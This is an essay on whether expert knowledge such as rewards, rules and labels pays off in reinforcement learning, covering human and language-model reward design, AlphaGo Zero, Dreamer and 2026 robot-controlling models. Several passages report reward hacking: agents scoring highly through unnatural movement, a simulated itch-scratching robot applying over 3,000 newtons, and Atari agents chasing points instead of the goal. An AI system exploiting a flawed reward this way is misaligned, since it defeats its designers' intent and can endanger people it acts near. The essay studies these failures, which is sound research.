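A person has to write and test every rule, potential and mask, and learning curves don't include that work. Whether the speed-up is worth that work depends on how much time or money each step takes and how often the designer can reuse the knowledge.

### Counting steps and hours

Let N₀ be the number of steps an agent needs without the knowledge and N₁ the number it needs with it. While getting the knowledge right, the designer throws away t training runs, then trains n agents with the finished version. The steps saved over the whole project are

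saved = n(N₀ − N₁) − t · N₁

Suppose N₀ is 10 million steps, N₁ is 4 million and the designer discards three runs. If only one agent uses the result, the project takes 6 million more steps than training without the expert knowledge, even though the published learning curve shows 6 million fewer. With two agents the totals are equal, and with ten the project saves 48 million steps.

If the expert worked for three hours, each hour saved 16 million steps. In a simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second, that is about 4.4 hours of machine time, which is probably cheaper than an hour of the expert's time. On a real robot that takes ten steps per second, it is about 440 hours of practice, which costs much more than an hour of the expert's time. If the agent also needed an object recogniser, labelling 25,000 images like those in the Minecraft system could add 69 hours at ten seconds each, and the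 saving would drop below 0.7 million steps per hour of work.

The formula is pessimistic in one way, because designers usually stop a bad run early. It also doesn't cover tasks that the agent never learns by itself. For those tasks, N₀ has no finite value, and designers can only get a working agent by paying for the knowledge.

### What 51 people did with three methods

Studies rarely record how long people spent supplying knowledge to the agent. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) did so in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, where they asked 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers to speed up a tabular Q-learning agent. Nobody worked with a neural network or with pixels, so the study can't show how hard the same job would be with an agent that learns from pixels, which would also need a way to recognise whatever the designer refers to.

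The participants tried up to three methods:

- Abstraction: the designer merges states that seem equivalent, so that the agent has fewer values to learn.
- Reward shaping: the designer adds rewards for progress.
- Similarity: the designer writes a function σ that rates how alike two situations are, from 0 to 1. What the agent learns in one then also changes its values in the other.

The researchers devised the similarity method themselves. Whenever the agent corrects one value by α · δ, where α is the learning rate and δ is the error, it also corrects each similar value by α · σ · δ, where σ is the designer's rating of how similar the two are. For example, if the designer rated a move and its mirror image 0.5 similar and the agent raises the move's value by 0.1, it raises the mirror image's value by 0.05.

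Students had 45 minutes per method, with a week between sessions, and could test their agents as they worked. The first 16 used abstraction and similarity in a simple football game that already included a shaping reward. An agent without the students' help won 61% of games on average during training. The similarity agents won 68% and the abstraction agents won 43%, and most students who used abstraction made the agent worse.

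Another 16 students worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey on a 20 by 20 grid. The score is the number of turns they need to catch it, so lower is better. The researchers also combined each student's shaping and similarity code:

| Method | Average during training | After training | Agents that beat the plain one during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 36 | |
| Abstraction | 132 | 55 | 4 of 16 |
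| Similarity | 110 | 33 | 14 of 16 |
| Shaping | 45 | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Shaping and similarity | 37 | 29 | 14 of 16 |

Nearly all the shaping functions rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey, and this simple idea was enough. The few agents that did worse than the plain one needed 4 to 120 times as many turns.

The last 16 students worked on a version of Super Mario, and 34 of their 48 agents did no better than the plain agent. The obvious hint, to move right, sends Mario into gaps and enemies. Each test also took up to half a minute instead of a few seconds, which used up much of the 45 minutes.

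Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that shaping is the most natural method for most designers. The students' ratings only partly support this. In Pursuit, they rated shaping (7.1 out of 10) and abstraction (7.3) about equally appropriate, and similarity less so (5.7). In Mario, they gave similarity 8.3 and shaping only 4.7, even though 13 of the 16 similarity agents had failed.

Each of the three experts worked on one task, with no time limit. They took about half an hour per method in football, three hours in Pursuit, and two to two and a half hours in Mario. Their shaping and similarity agents all learned faster than the baseline, even in Mario. The experts' experience may explain this, but the Pursuit and Mario experts also spent several times as long as the students, and the Mario expert's agents trained for 200,000 games instead of 7,500.

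However, more time did not always help. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen shaping functions and found the first was the best. The Mario expert said the shaping functions got worse as more time went into them. In the accounting above, most of those attempts count as discarded runs that gained nothing.

### Tuning a reward until it works

Most people design rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described their reward design process, and all eight had used trial and error.

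Booth and colleagues tested how this affects the reward, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents met the real goal. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. With one reward, double DQN spent about 139,000 training steps without hunger, compared with about 15,000 for A2C, a close relative of A3C. An expert who tunes a reward with one algorithm may therefore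 be fitting it to that algorithm as much as to the task. Comparisons between algorithms can also be unfair if the researchers first tuned the reward on their own method.

The team then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. On average, each person tried four rewards. The agents could have learned from a reward for the goal alone, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

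53% of the rewards were wrong for at least one layout of the grid, meaning that the best policy for the reward was not the best policy for the goal. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, but only 47% were correct when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only easy layouts could have missed the mistake.

One participant set the reward at −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though each number looks sensible on its own. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, and it would risk getting thirsty if it walked to distant food. Most participants (83%) described rewards as marks for how good each situation is, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds them up over time.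 The key bonus that an agent can collect forever comes from the same oversight.

The study also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning they had tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. But reward rankings barely agree between algorithms, so even a well-chosen reward will often do worse than some alternative on one of the three. The result is therefore better evidence that rewards don't transfer between algorithms than that the participants chose badly. The study used a single small grid world, and an hour is less time than a real project would take.

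### Language models that write and test rewards

A language model can write dozens of rewards in the time a person needs for one. Eureka, a 2023 system, set the pattern for most later work. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes it, the model takes a task description and the environment's source code and writes several reward programs. The system trains a policy with each and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then gives the model data on how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes a new batch.

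Testing the rewards is essential. In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. The policy trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained with the worst never succeeded.

This kind of search also uses many environment steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods. A typical search tried eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained each policy for a million steps, for a total of 40 million. At the speeds assumed above, that would take 11 hours in a simulator or 46 days on a real robot. Injected knowledge is supposed to save environment steps by using human hours, but this kind of search does the reverse, so it makes sense where steps are easy to collect. CARD, a method that tests one reward per round, used about a tenth of the steps and lost less performance than that difference would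 suggest.

Human know-how about reward design added little to the search. The researchers tested 30 variations on these methods, and only four clearly helped, including a simpler summary of the results and a memory of the last four attempts. Giving the model tips on reward engineering did not clearly help. How closely a reward matched the benchmark's own had almost no correlation with how well the policy did, so the successful rewards weren't copies of human ones.

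Language models can also supply a plan, which a designer then turns into a potential. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with four models of the time. When prompted for every move in three tiny grid worlds, the models produced a working plan in only two of the 12 combinations of model and world. Adding a program that rejected impossible moves helped, but somebody has to give that program the rules of the world.

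The models did better when they only had to put sub-goals in order, such as picking up the key before opening the door. The potential was then the number of sub-goals the agent had reached. Complete plans sped up Q-learning the most, but even a plan with one correct sub-goal helped, whereas incomplete lists of moves did not. Current models are far more capable, so the failure rates are out of date. The advantage of sub-goals may last longer, since they leave the agent to work out the individual moves.

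### Against a reward that experts wrote

GT Sophy, an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that races better than the best human players, learned from a reward that reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined over a long time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead gave a language model one sentence asking for an agent that wins races, obeys motorsport rules and is a good sport.

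In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents with five of them. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compared the agents in pairs and picked the best. One of the researchers then commented on how that agent drove, and the comment went into the next prompt. The table shows the results of ten complete searches per version. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

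| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The method always produced an acceptable driver when people gave a few comments per search, but usually didn't without them. The three agents that beat GT Sophy show that a machine-written reward can match one that experts refined for years, although most searches fell short of that. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both well behind today's, so newer ones might do better.

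The saving in human time is large, but it requires a lot of equipment time and some human preparation. A full GT Sophy training takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. Each trial agent trained for a fifth as long, so 20 of them use as much equipment time as four full trainings, before the final agent's training starts. Ma and colleagues also had to prepare a list of the game's variables, with clear names and comments, for the model to read.

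### Rules and labels for agents that see images

These reward programs read exact positions and speeds from a simulator. For an agent that learns from pixels, a model would also have to supply the features. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model turns an instruction into a reward machine, a small diagram of a task's stages, the events that lead from one to the next, and the rewards for those events. A vision-language model then labels the events in the images, such as "the drawer is open".

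The language model wrote rules for 12 tasks, ten times each, and 114 of the 120 results were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, which a program can detect, whereas a well-formed rule that is wrong may go unnoticed.

Labelling errors are more of a problem, so the system keeps a probability for each stage instead of trusting every label. Suppose the drawer has a 2% chance of opening at any step, and the labeller reports an open drawer 90% of the time when it is open and 5% of the time when it is closed. After one such report, the probability that the drawer is really open is

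(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

If the drawer stays open once opened, a second report in a row raises the probability to about 0.88. The system therefore doesn't treat the job as done after a single false alarm.

The table shows success rates for a simulated robot arm. The baseline is the better of two methods in which the vision-language model judges the whole task at once.

| Task | Model judges whole task | Stages, every label trusted | Stages with probabilities | Stages with true labels |
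|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Across the 12 tasks, machine labels worked about as well as true ones except in the closing task, because the labeller was worst at recognising a closed drawer or window. This is strong evidence that a model can replace much of the hand labelling that agents learning from pixels have needed.

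It is not yet evidence that a model can replace the expert altogether. Parac and Ardon trained the agents with rules written by experts and tested the machine-written rules separately. People also described the physical constraints of each environment and provided some correctly labelled recordings, from which the system estimated how often the labeller was wrong. Most of the agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, so these results don't measure how much interaction the knowledge saved. In the one test with live practice, PPO in a small grid world did as well with machine labels as with true ones.

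### Who checks the machine's work

Checking whether a reward program rewards the right thing is harder than checking whether it runs. It usually means scoring the trained agent, and the score can be wrong too. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of the agents. Of 67 policies for a walking or crawling humanoid, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote two scripts by hand, one that made the humanoid hop backwards and one that made it rock in place, and these scored about as well. People had designed the flawed benchmark reward, and the automated search had no way to detect the flaw.

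In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see in a video. Human ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 in simple arm tasks, but at only 0.36 in the assistance tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid.

Some systems also use a model to do the checking. In *RDA* (2026), a vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks, writes the reward and reviews the trained agent from images. In the comparison of six methods, *RDA* was less consistent on the assistance and humanoid tasks, where success is hard to see. The researchers also found a vision-language judge scoring clips in which the camera didn't show the outcome. In Gran Turismo, the model judge agreed with people 74% of the time, close to the 79%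 rate at which people agreed with each other. When it had only the video, it agreed with people 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A reward can also be checked before any training by comparing how it ranks recorded behaviour with how a person ranks it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure for this and warned that it can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person thinks. Ma and colleagues used the measure to filter rewards, but with preferences from their model judge instead of a person. The measure needed about 100 comparisons to be comfortably better than chance, but each search collected at most 40.

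The result still counts as human supervision if people check and correct the agents after giving the instruction. The Gran Turismo researcher did this by watching the agents and correcting their driving, which takes far less effort than writing a reward. If a model also evaluates the agents, the person has only given an instruction, and nobody has confirmed that the reward matches it. The model's knowledge comes largely from text that people wrote, but those people weren't describing this task and can't correct the model if it misinterprets the instruction.

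An expert could take responsibility for a machine-written reward by reading and approving it. This takes minutes, but participants in Booth and colleagues' study misjudged four-number rewards they had written themselves. A better review would also run the agent in layouts chosen to expose mistakes, such as food and water in opposite corners. Machine-written masks need this review most, because a false fact in a mask can make the task impossible. BlendRL's machine-written rules were less risky because people had dictated nearly all their content and the agent could learn to give the rules less weight.

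## Whether hand-given knowledge keeps its value as learners improve

An expert's rules and rewards give an agent a head start over agents that learn alone. If a newer algorithm learns the same task ten times faster without help, the head start shrinks, and the old rules might even hold the new agent back. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks this has happened repeatedly.

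### The argument of The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases the argument on four observations about the history of AI:

1. People who design AI systems keep trying to put what they know into them.
2. At first, the systems always get better.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

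General methods tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge because the price of computation keeps falling. If an agent's computing power never changed, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve it. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to benefit from it as much as general methods do.

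Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997 while most researchers were working on methods based on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the vocal tract.

Sutton's few well-chosen examples can't establish a general law, and one of them is evidence against it. He notes that modern vision networks have dropped most hand-made features but still use convolution. Convolution is itself a simple human idea about space and symmetry, both of which he lists among the things researchers should stop building in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply to the essay, *A Better Lesson* (2019), six days later.

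Sutton's current position is at least as strong. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, describe their new company, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. On that view, a rule that an expert writes before training and nobody revises would lose its value.

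### Go with and without human games

Go is the best test among Sutton's examples because DeepMind built strong Go programs both with and without human knowledge. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves. It also used hand-made input features and judged positions partly by quickly playing out the rest of the game.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed all of this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. All earlier programs had used a rule that worked like an action mask and stopped them from filling in their own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule, so it could consider every legal move.

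The program still relied on some human knowledge. It had a scoring method and the exact rules, which let it simulate the result of any move. Its designers also arranged its input as a 19 by 19 image and used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

With no human teacher, the program got its training targets from search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. The program then runs 1,600 simulations from that position, mostly following promising moves, and the number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own. Training reduces

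l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is 1 if the player won and −1 if they lost. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.10, but the search spent 40% of its visits on it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 0.40, and the next search starts from a better guess.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it won a match against AlphaGo Lee 100–0. By itself, that score is weak evidence about the value of human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 means winning about 75% of games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, so the design could account for most of that lead.

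The match against AlphaGo Master is more informative because Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and quick playouts. The larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. This supports Sutton's third observation, although it compares only one program of each kind and can't show which human contribution made Master weaker. Master was also not limited to human ability, since it had beaten top professionals 60–0.

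Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network solely to predict expert moves. It played better than the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero, at first, but lost its lead within 24 hours. It was still better at predicting human moves, so AlphaGo Zero had probably learned to play differently from humans. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. One sentence from a teacher might have saved it many games.

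### Replacing hand-set choices with learned ones

Expert knowledge can also hide in an agent's settings. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took four choices that designers of Atari agents usually make by hand and let the agent learn a replacement for each. They compared the two versions on 57 games:

| Hand-set choice | Learned replacement | Which did better |
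|---|---|---|
| Repeat every action four times | The agent decides how long to repeat an action | Hand-set, by very little |
| Use a fixed discount factor | The agent adjusts it during training | Learned, slightly |
| Clip every reward to between −1 and 1 | The agent rescales its returns (PopArt) | Hand-set, clearly |
| Shrink the picture, remove the colour and stack four frames | The agent gets the full picture and has an LSTM for memory | Learned |

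PopArt tracks the average μ and spread σ of the returns, and has the network predict a normalized value n. The real value is μ + σn. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 5 and n is 2, so the value is 10. If larger rewards raise σ to 10, the program halves the weights of the last layer, so n falls to 1 and the value stays at 10.

Clipping did better overall, perhaps because it changes the agent's goal as well as the scale of the rewards. An agent with clipped rewards tries to score often, which is a good strategy in many Atari games. In others, such as Centipede, clipping left the agent stuck with a poor strategy.

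Agents that learned from the raw rewards, or without any discounting, did very badly on the whole. The hand-set choices about rewards and discounting were solving real problems, so the designers could drop them only once they had another solution.

Hessel and colleagues then ran both agents, without retuning, on 28 tasks in which the agent controls a simulated body. The agent with learned settings did much better. On average, it also beat an A3C agent tuned for those tasks, though it didn't win on every one. Knowledge that was harmless or helpful in Atari was a handicap here. The agent with learned settings still relied on its designers, who had supplied ways of finding good settings instead of the settings themselves.

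### Diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes experienced players about 20 minutes. They have to collect wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. Earlier agents needed recordings of human play or a planned series of practice tasks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Dreamer that learned to find diamonds without either, using the same settings as for over 150 other tasks.

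Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The actor and critic then train on short imagined sequences instead of real ones, so the agent learns more from each real step. The world model is also trained to reconstruct the screen image from its own compressed version of it. The image therefore serves as a correct answer on every frame, as the human-designed label for enemies did for the Doom agent's vision layers. In tests on 14 tasks, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on this reconstruction and less on predicting rewards.

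All ten of Dreamer's Minecraft runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the rival agents did. But by the end of training, Dreamer got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

The agent trained "without human data" also relied on human knowledge. It earned a point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. Someone who knew the game worked out that list, which gives the agent a lot of information about what counts as progress. Unlike the key bonus, each milestone's point was available only once per episode, so the agent couldn't collect it in a loop. The designers also gave the agent single actions for crafting items, made blocks easier to break, and showed it which milestones it had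 already reached.

So the experiment shows that an agent can get the diamond without being shown how to play, but not that it could have done so with a reward for the diamond alone. A later system, Dreamer 4, also relies on human knowledge of the route. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a series of prompts leads the agent through intermediate tasks towards the diamond.

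### A lower ceiling or a poor return on the work

Sutton makes two independent claims. The first is that built-in knowledge limits how good an agent can become. The second is that supplying it is a poor use of researchers' time, because it takes time away from work on general methods.

Knowledge sets a ceiling when the agent can't get around it. A mask that forbids a necessary action is one case, and a fixed list of features is another. Suppose two junctions in a maze look different on the screen but have the same description in the feature list. Going left is worth 10 points at one and nothing at the other, and going right is the reverse. An agent that sees only the features has to use the same probability of going left, p, at both. If it meets them equally often, its average is

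½ · 10p + ½ · 10(1 − p) = 5

whatever p is. An agent that sees the pixels can learn to score 10. More training or a larger network doesn't help the first agent, so its disadvantage grows as learners improve.

Most of the other methods let the agent outgrow the knowledge it was given. Potentials don't change the best policies, advice can fade, and an agent can learn to ignore an extra input. Training can completely overwrite rules that only set a network's starting weights. However, an agent that can outgrow the knowledge won't necessarily do so. Training could have moved AlphaGo Master away from the human moves it started from, but it still ended up weaker than the program trained without them. Its fixed features may have been the reason, or starting from human moves may have kept it from exploring other ways to play.

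Even knowledge that doesn't limit an agent's final performance loses value as learners improve. In the earlier example, three hours of an expert's work saved 48 million steps across ten agents. Suppose a new algorithm needs only a tenth as many steps, with or without the knowledge. The same three hours then save 4.8 million steps, or 1.6 million per hour of work. In a simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second, each hour of the expert's work saves about 27 minutes of machine time. On a robot that takes ten steps per second, it saves about 44 hours of practice. The knowledge may therefore stop being worth the expert's time in simulated games but still be worth it on robots.

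Human feedback quickly produced a good player of the Atari game Bowling, but a better learner has since passed its score. Deep TAMER averaged about 180 points after 15 minutes of human feedback. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer reached 250 with no human feedback, though it took 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

In Montezuma's Revenge, however, Dreamer averaged 1,852 points after 200 million frames, below the human reference score of 4,753. Go-Explore had scored over 1.7 million using knowledge of the game's rooms and keys, though it trained for billions of frames. When an agent rarely finds any reward by itself, a better learner may have little to learn from, and knowledge about where to explore keeps its value longer.

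### When trials are expensive

Sutton's examples come mainly from areas where computers can supply large amounts of practice or data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At an hour per game on a real board, those games would take about 560 years. Dreamer's 100 million steps in Minecraft would take a robot almost four months of nonstop operation at ten steps per second.

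Cheaper computation doesn't make a robot arm move faster, but it can help indirectly, through better simulators and through world models like Dreamer's that learn more from each real step. Hafner and colleagues found that larger versions of Dreamer needed less interaction to learn a task. Someone who needs a robot to assemble parts this month, however, can't wait for better algorithms. HIL-SERL, which learned such tasks within a few hours, relied on human demonstrations and corrections.

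### Agents that fail on easier games

Another reason to keep human knowledge is that an agent can score highly without understanding the task well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on Atari games modified to be easier, or at least no harder. The modifications came from HackAtari, software that changes values in a game's memory while it runs and offers over 200 variations. In Freeway, for example, the cars stop moving, which makes the road easy to cross. In Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

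The Pong variation tests for the shortcut described earlier, in which agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. An agent that follows the ball should find the variation no harder than the original. Harder games would test for the shortcut less clearly, because a lower score might just reflect the added difficulty.

The team picked 15 games with one variation each and had about 130 people play them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Their scores rose on the altered version in 13 games, usually by a lot, and fell in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games.

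The comparison makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents were already doing badly, so the 15 games aren't representative of all possible changes. People could also keep learning while they played the altered game, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed. Still, crossing a road with no moving cars shouldn't take much practice, and the agents had trained for 200 million frames.

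Knowledge about objects helped only partly. Colour changes hardly affected agents that worked from a list of objects, and SCoBots, whose decision trees use relations between objects, had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%. But most agents with object lists also lost a lot of performance when the game's mechanics changed. An object list identifies what is in the game, but an agent can still learn the wrong way to act on it. BlendRL's rules about ladders and divers also specify what to do, which is probably why it did better when the enemies disappeared.

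Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents need more human assumptions built in, but their results don't quite settle the question. IMPALA learns from pixels, without a list of objects, yet its average score on the altered games stayed above the human level. It has a larger network than the other pixel agents and a different training method, so better general learners may close some of the gap without an expert's help.

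Kangaroo gives less reason for that hope. The agents prefer fighting monkeys to rescuing the joey, which the researchers call misaligned with the human goal. The game awards points for punching monkeys, and a more powerful learner would only get better at collecting those points, because nothing in its training marks the rescue as the goal.

### General-purpose models that control robots

In 2026, large general-purpose models began to take over jobs that once needed task-specific rules. These models learn from huge amounts of text and images and apply that knowledge to new tasks, so nobody has to specify, for example, that keys open doors.

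For a while, AI models needed a lot of help to control a body. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several models control of simulated and real robots. When the models moved a robot arm directly, the best completed 5.5% of the kitchen tasks, and no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. They did far better when they could instruct a separate network that had already learned to handle the movements.

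Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, which painted the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. On a real two-armed robot, the model succeeded in 19.6% of attempts across 16 tasks. Two months later, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

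Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closest to a test of sample efficiency. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and factory tasks. For each task, it had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano and fitted every part onto a moving cart. But none of the models got a full load of laundry into the washing machine, and they put only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts.

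Five episodes is far fewer than the 12,000 that A3C needed to learn which food to pick up in Minecraft, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The models' earlier training took enormous amounts of data and computation, but a user with a new task does not have to repeat that training.

General models are also overtaking systems designed for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot skill, ahead of every dedicated system, although robots remain slow and most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. In one company's experiment, restricting a model to a hand-made set of movements seems to have held it back. Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on an object-selection test when it controlled the robot from camera images,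 compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose from predefined movements, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but a fixed set of movements can limit a capable agent just as a fixed list of features does.

These models use the general learning methods and vast computation that Sutton favors, but what they learned came mostly from people. In Sequoia Capital's interview, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he wants agents to learn from experience instead. Dedicated robot systems depend on people too. An interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes how a person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. People still supply these systems with knowledge,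 but now much more of it as examples and much less as rules for one task.

### What people can tell a better player

Advice about individual actions loses its value first. In the study of people supervising a simulated robot, their corrections were better than the robot's own choice in 52% to 70% of cases. Suppose a good correction gains as much as a bad one loses. If people are right with probability q, each correction gains on average

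q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

At 70%, that is 0.4 of a good correction's gain, and at 52% it is only 0.04. As the robot improves, q can fall below 50%, and the person's corrections then do more harm than good. The person may still be right in rare situations the robot has never met, so it makes sense to step in less often and more selectively.

A person can define success at a task without being good at it. AlphaGo Zero needed no advice about moves, but it couldn't have learned without the rules and a way to score the final position. In the humanoid test, people wrote down what counted as success, such as making coffee by pouring at least 150 millilitres of water through the dripper and spilling no more than 5%.

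Some goals are harder to put into numbers. Berman and colleagues found that on tasks whose objectives were hard to specify, controllers that language models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than controllers the same models coded directly. In Gran Turismo, agents already race better than the best people, but a few human comments still determined whether the resulting drivers were reliably acceptable or mostly unacceptable. The people commenting couldn't have beaten the agent, but they could tell when its driving was unsportsmanlike.

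People also know things about a particular place that no general model could have learned beforehand, such as which shelf is loose or which machine is due for repair. A capable model can use such a fact once told, without anyone having to build a detector or shaping potential for it. Stating the fact takes only a sentence, so even a small benefit justifies the effort.

Hand-written rules are still useful for hard limits, because asking a model to respect a limit doesn't guarantee that it will. *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), an essay on connecting language models to robots, warns that slow responses and lower reliability matter most in safety-critical uses, but expects both problems to be solved eventually. Until then, a robot that works near people needs something faster than the model to stop it. An engineer can write a rule that halts the arm whenever a hand comes too close, and run it on a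 separate controller. The rule is worth including even if it slows the robot down and the engineer is never as good as the robot at folding a shirt.
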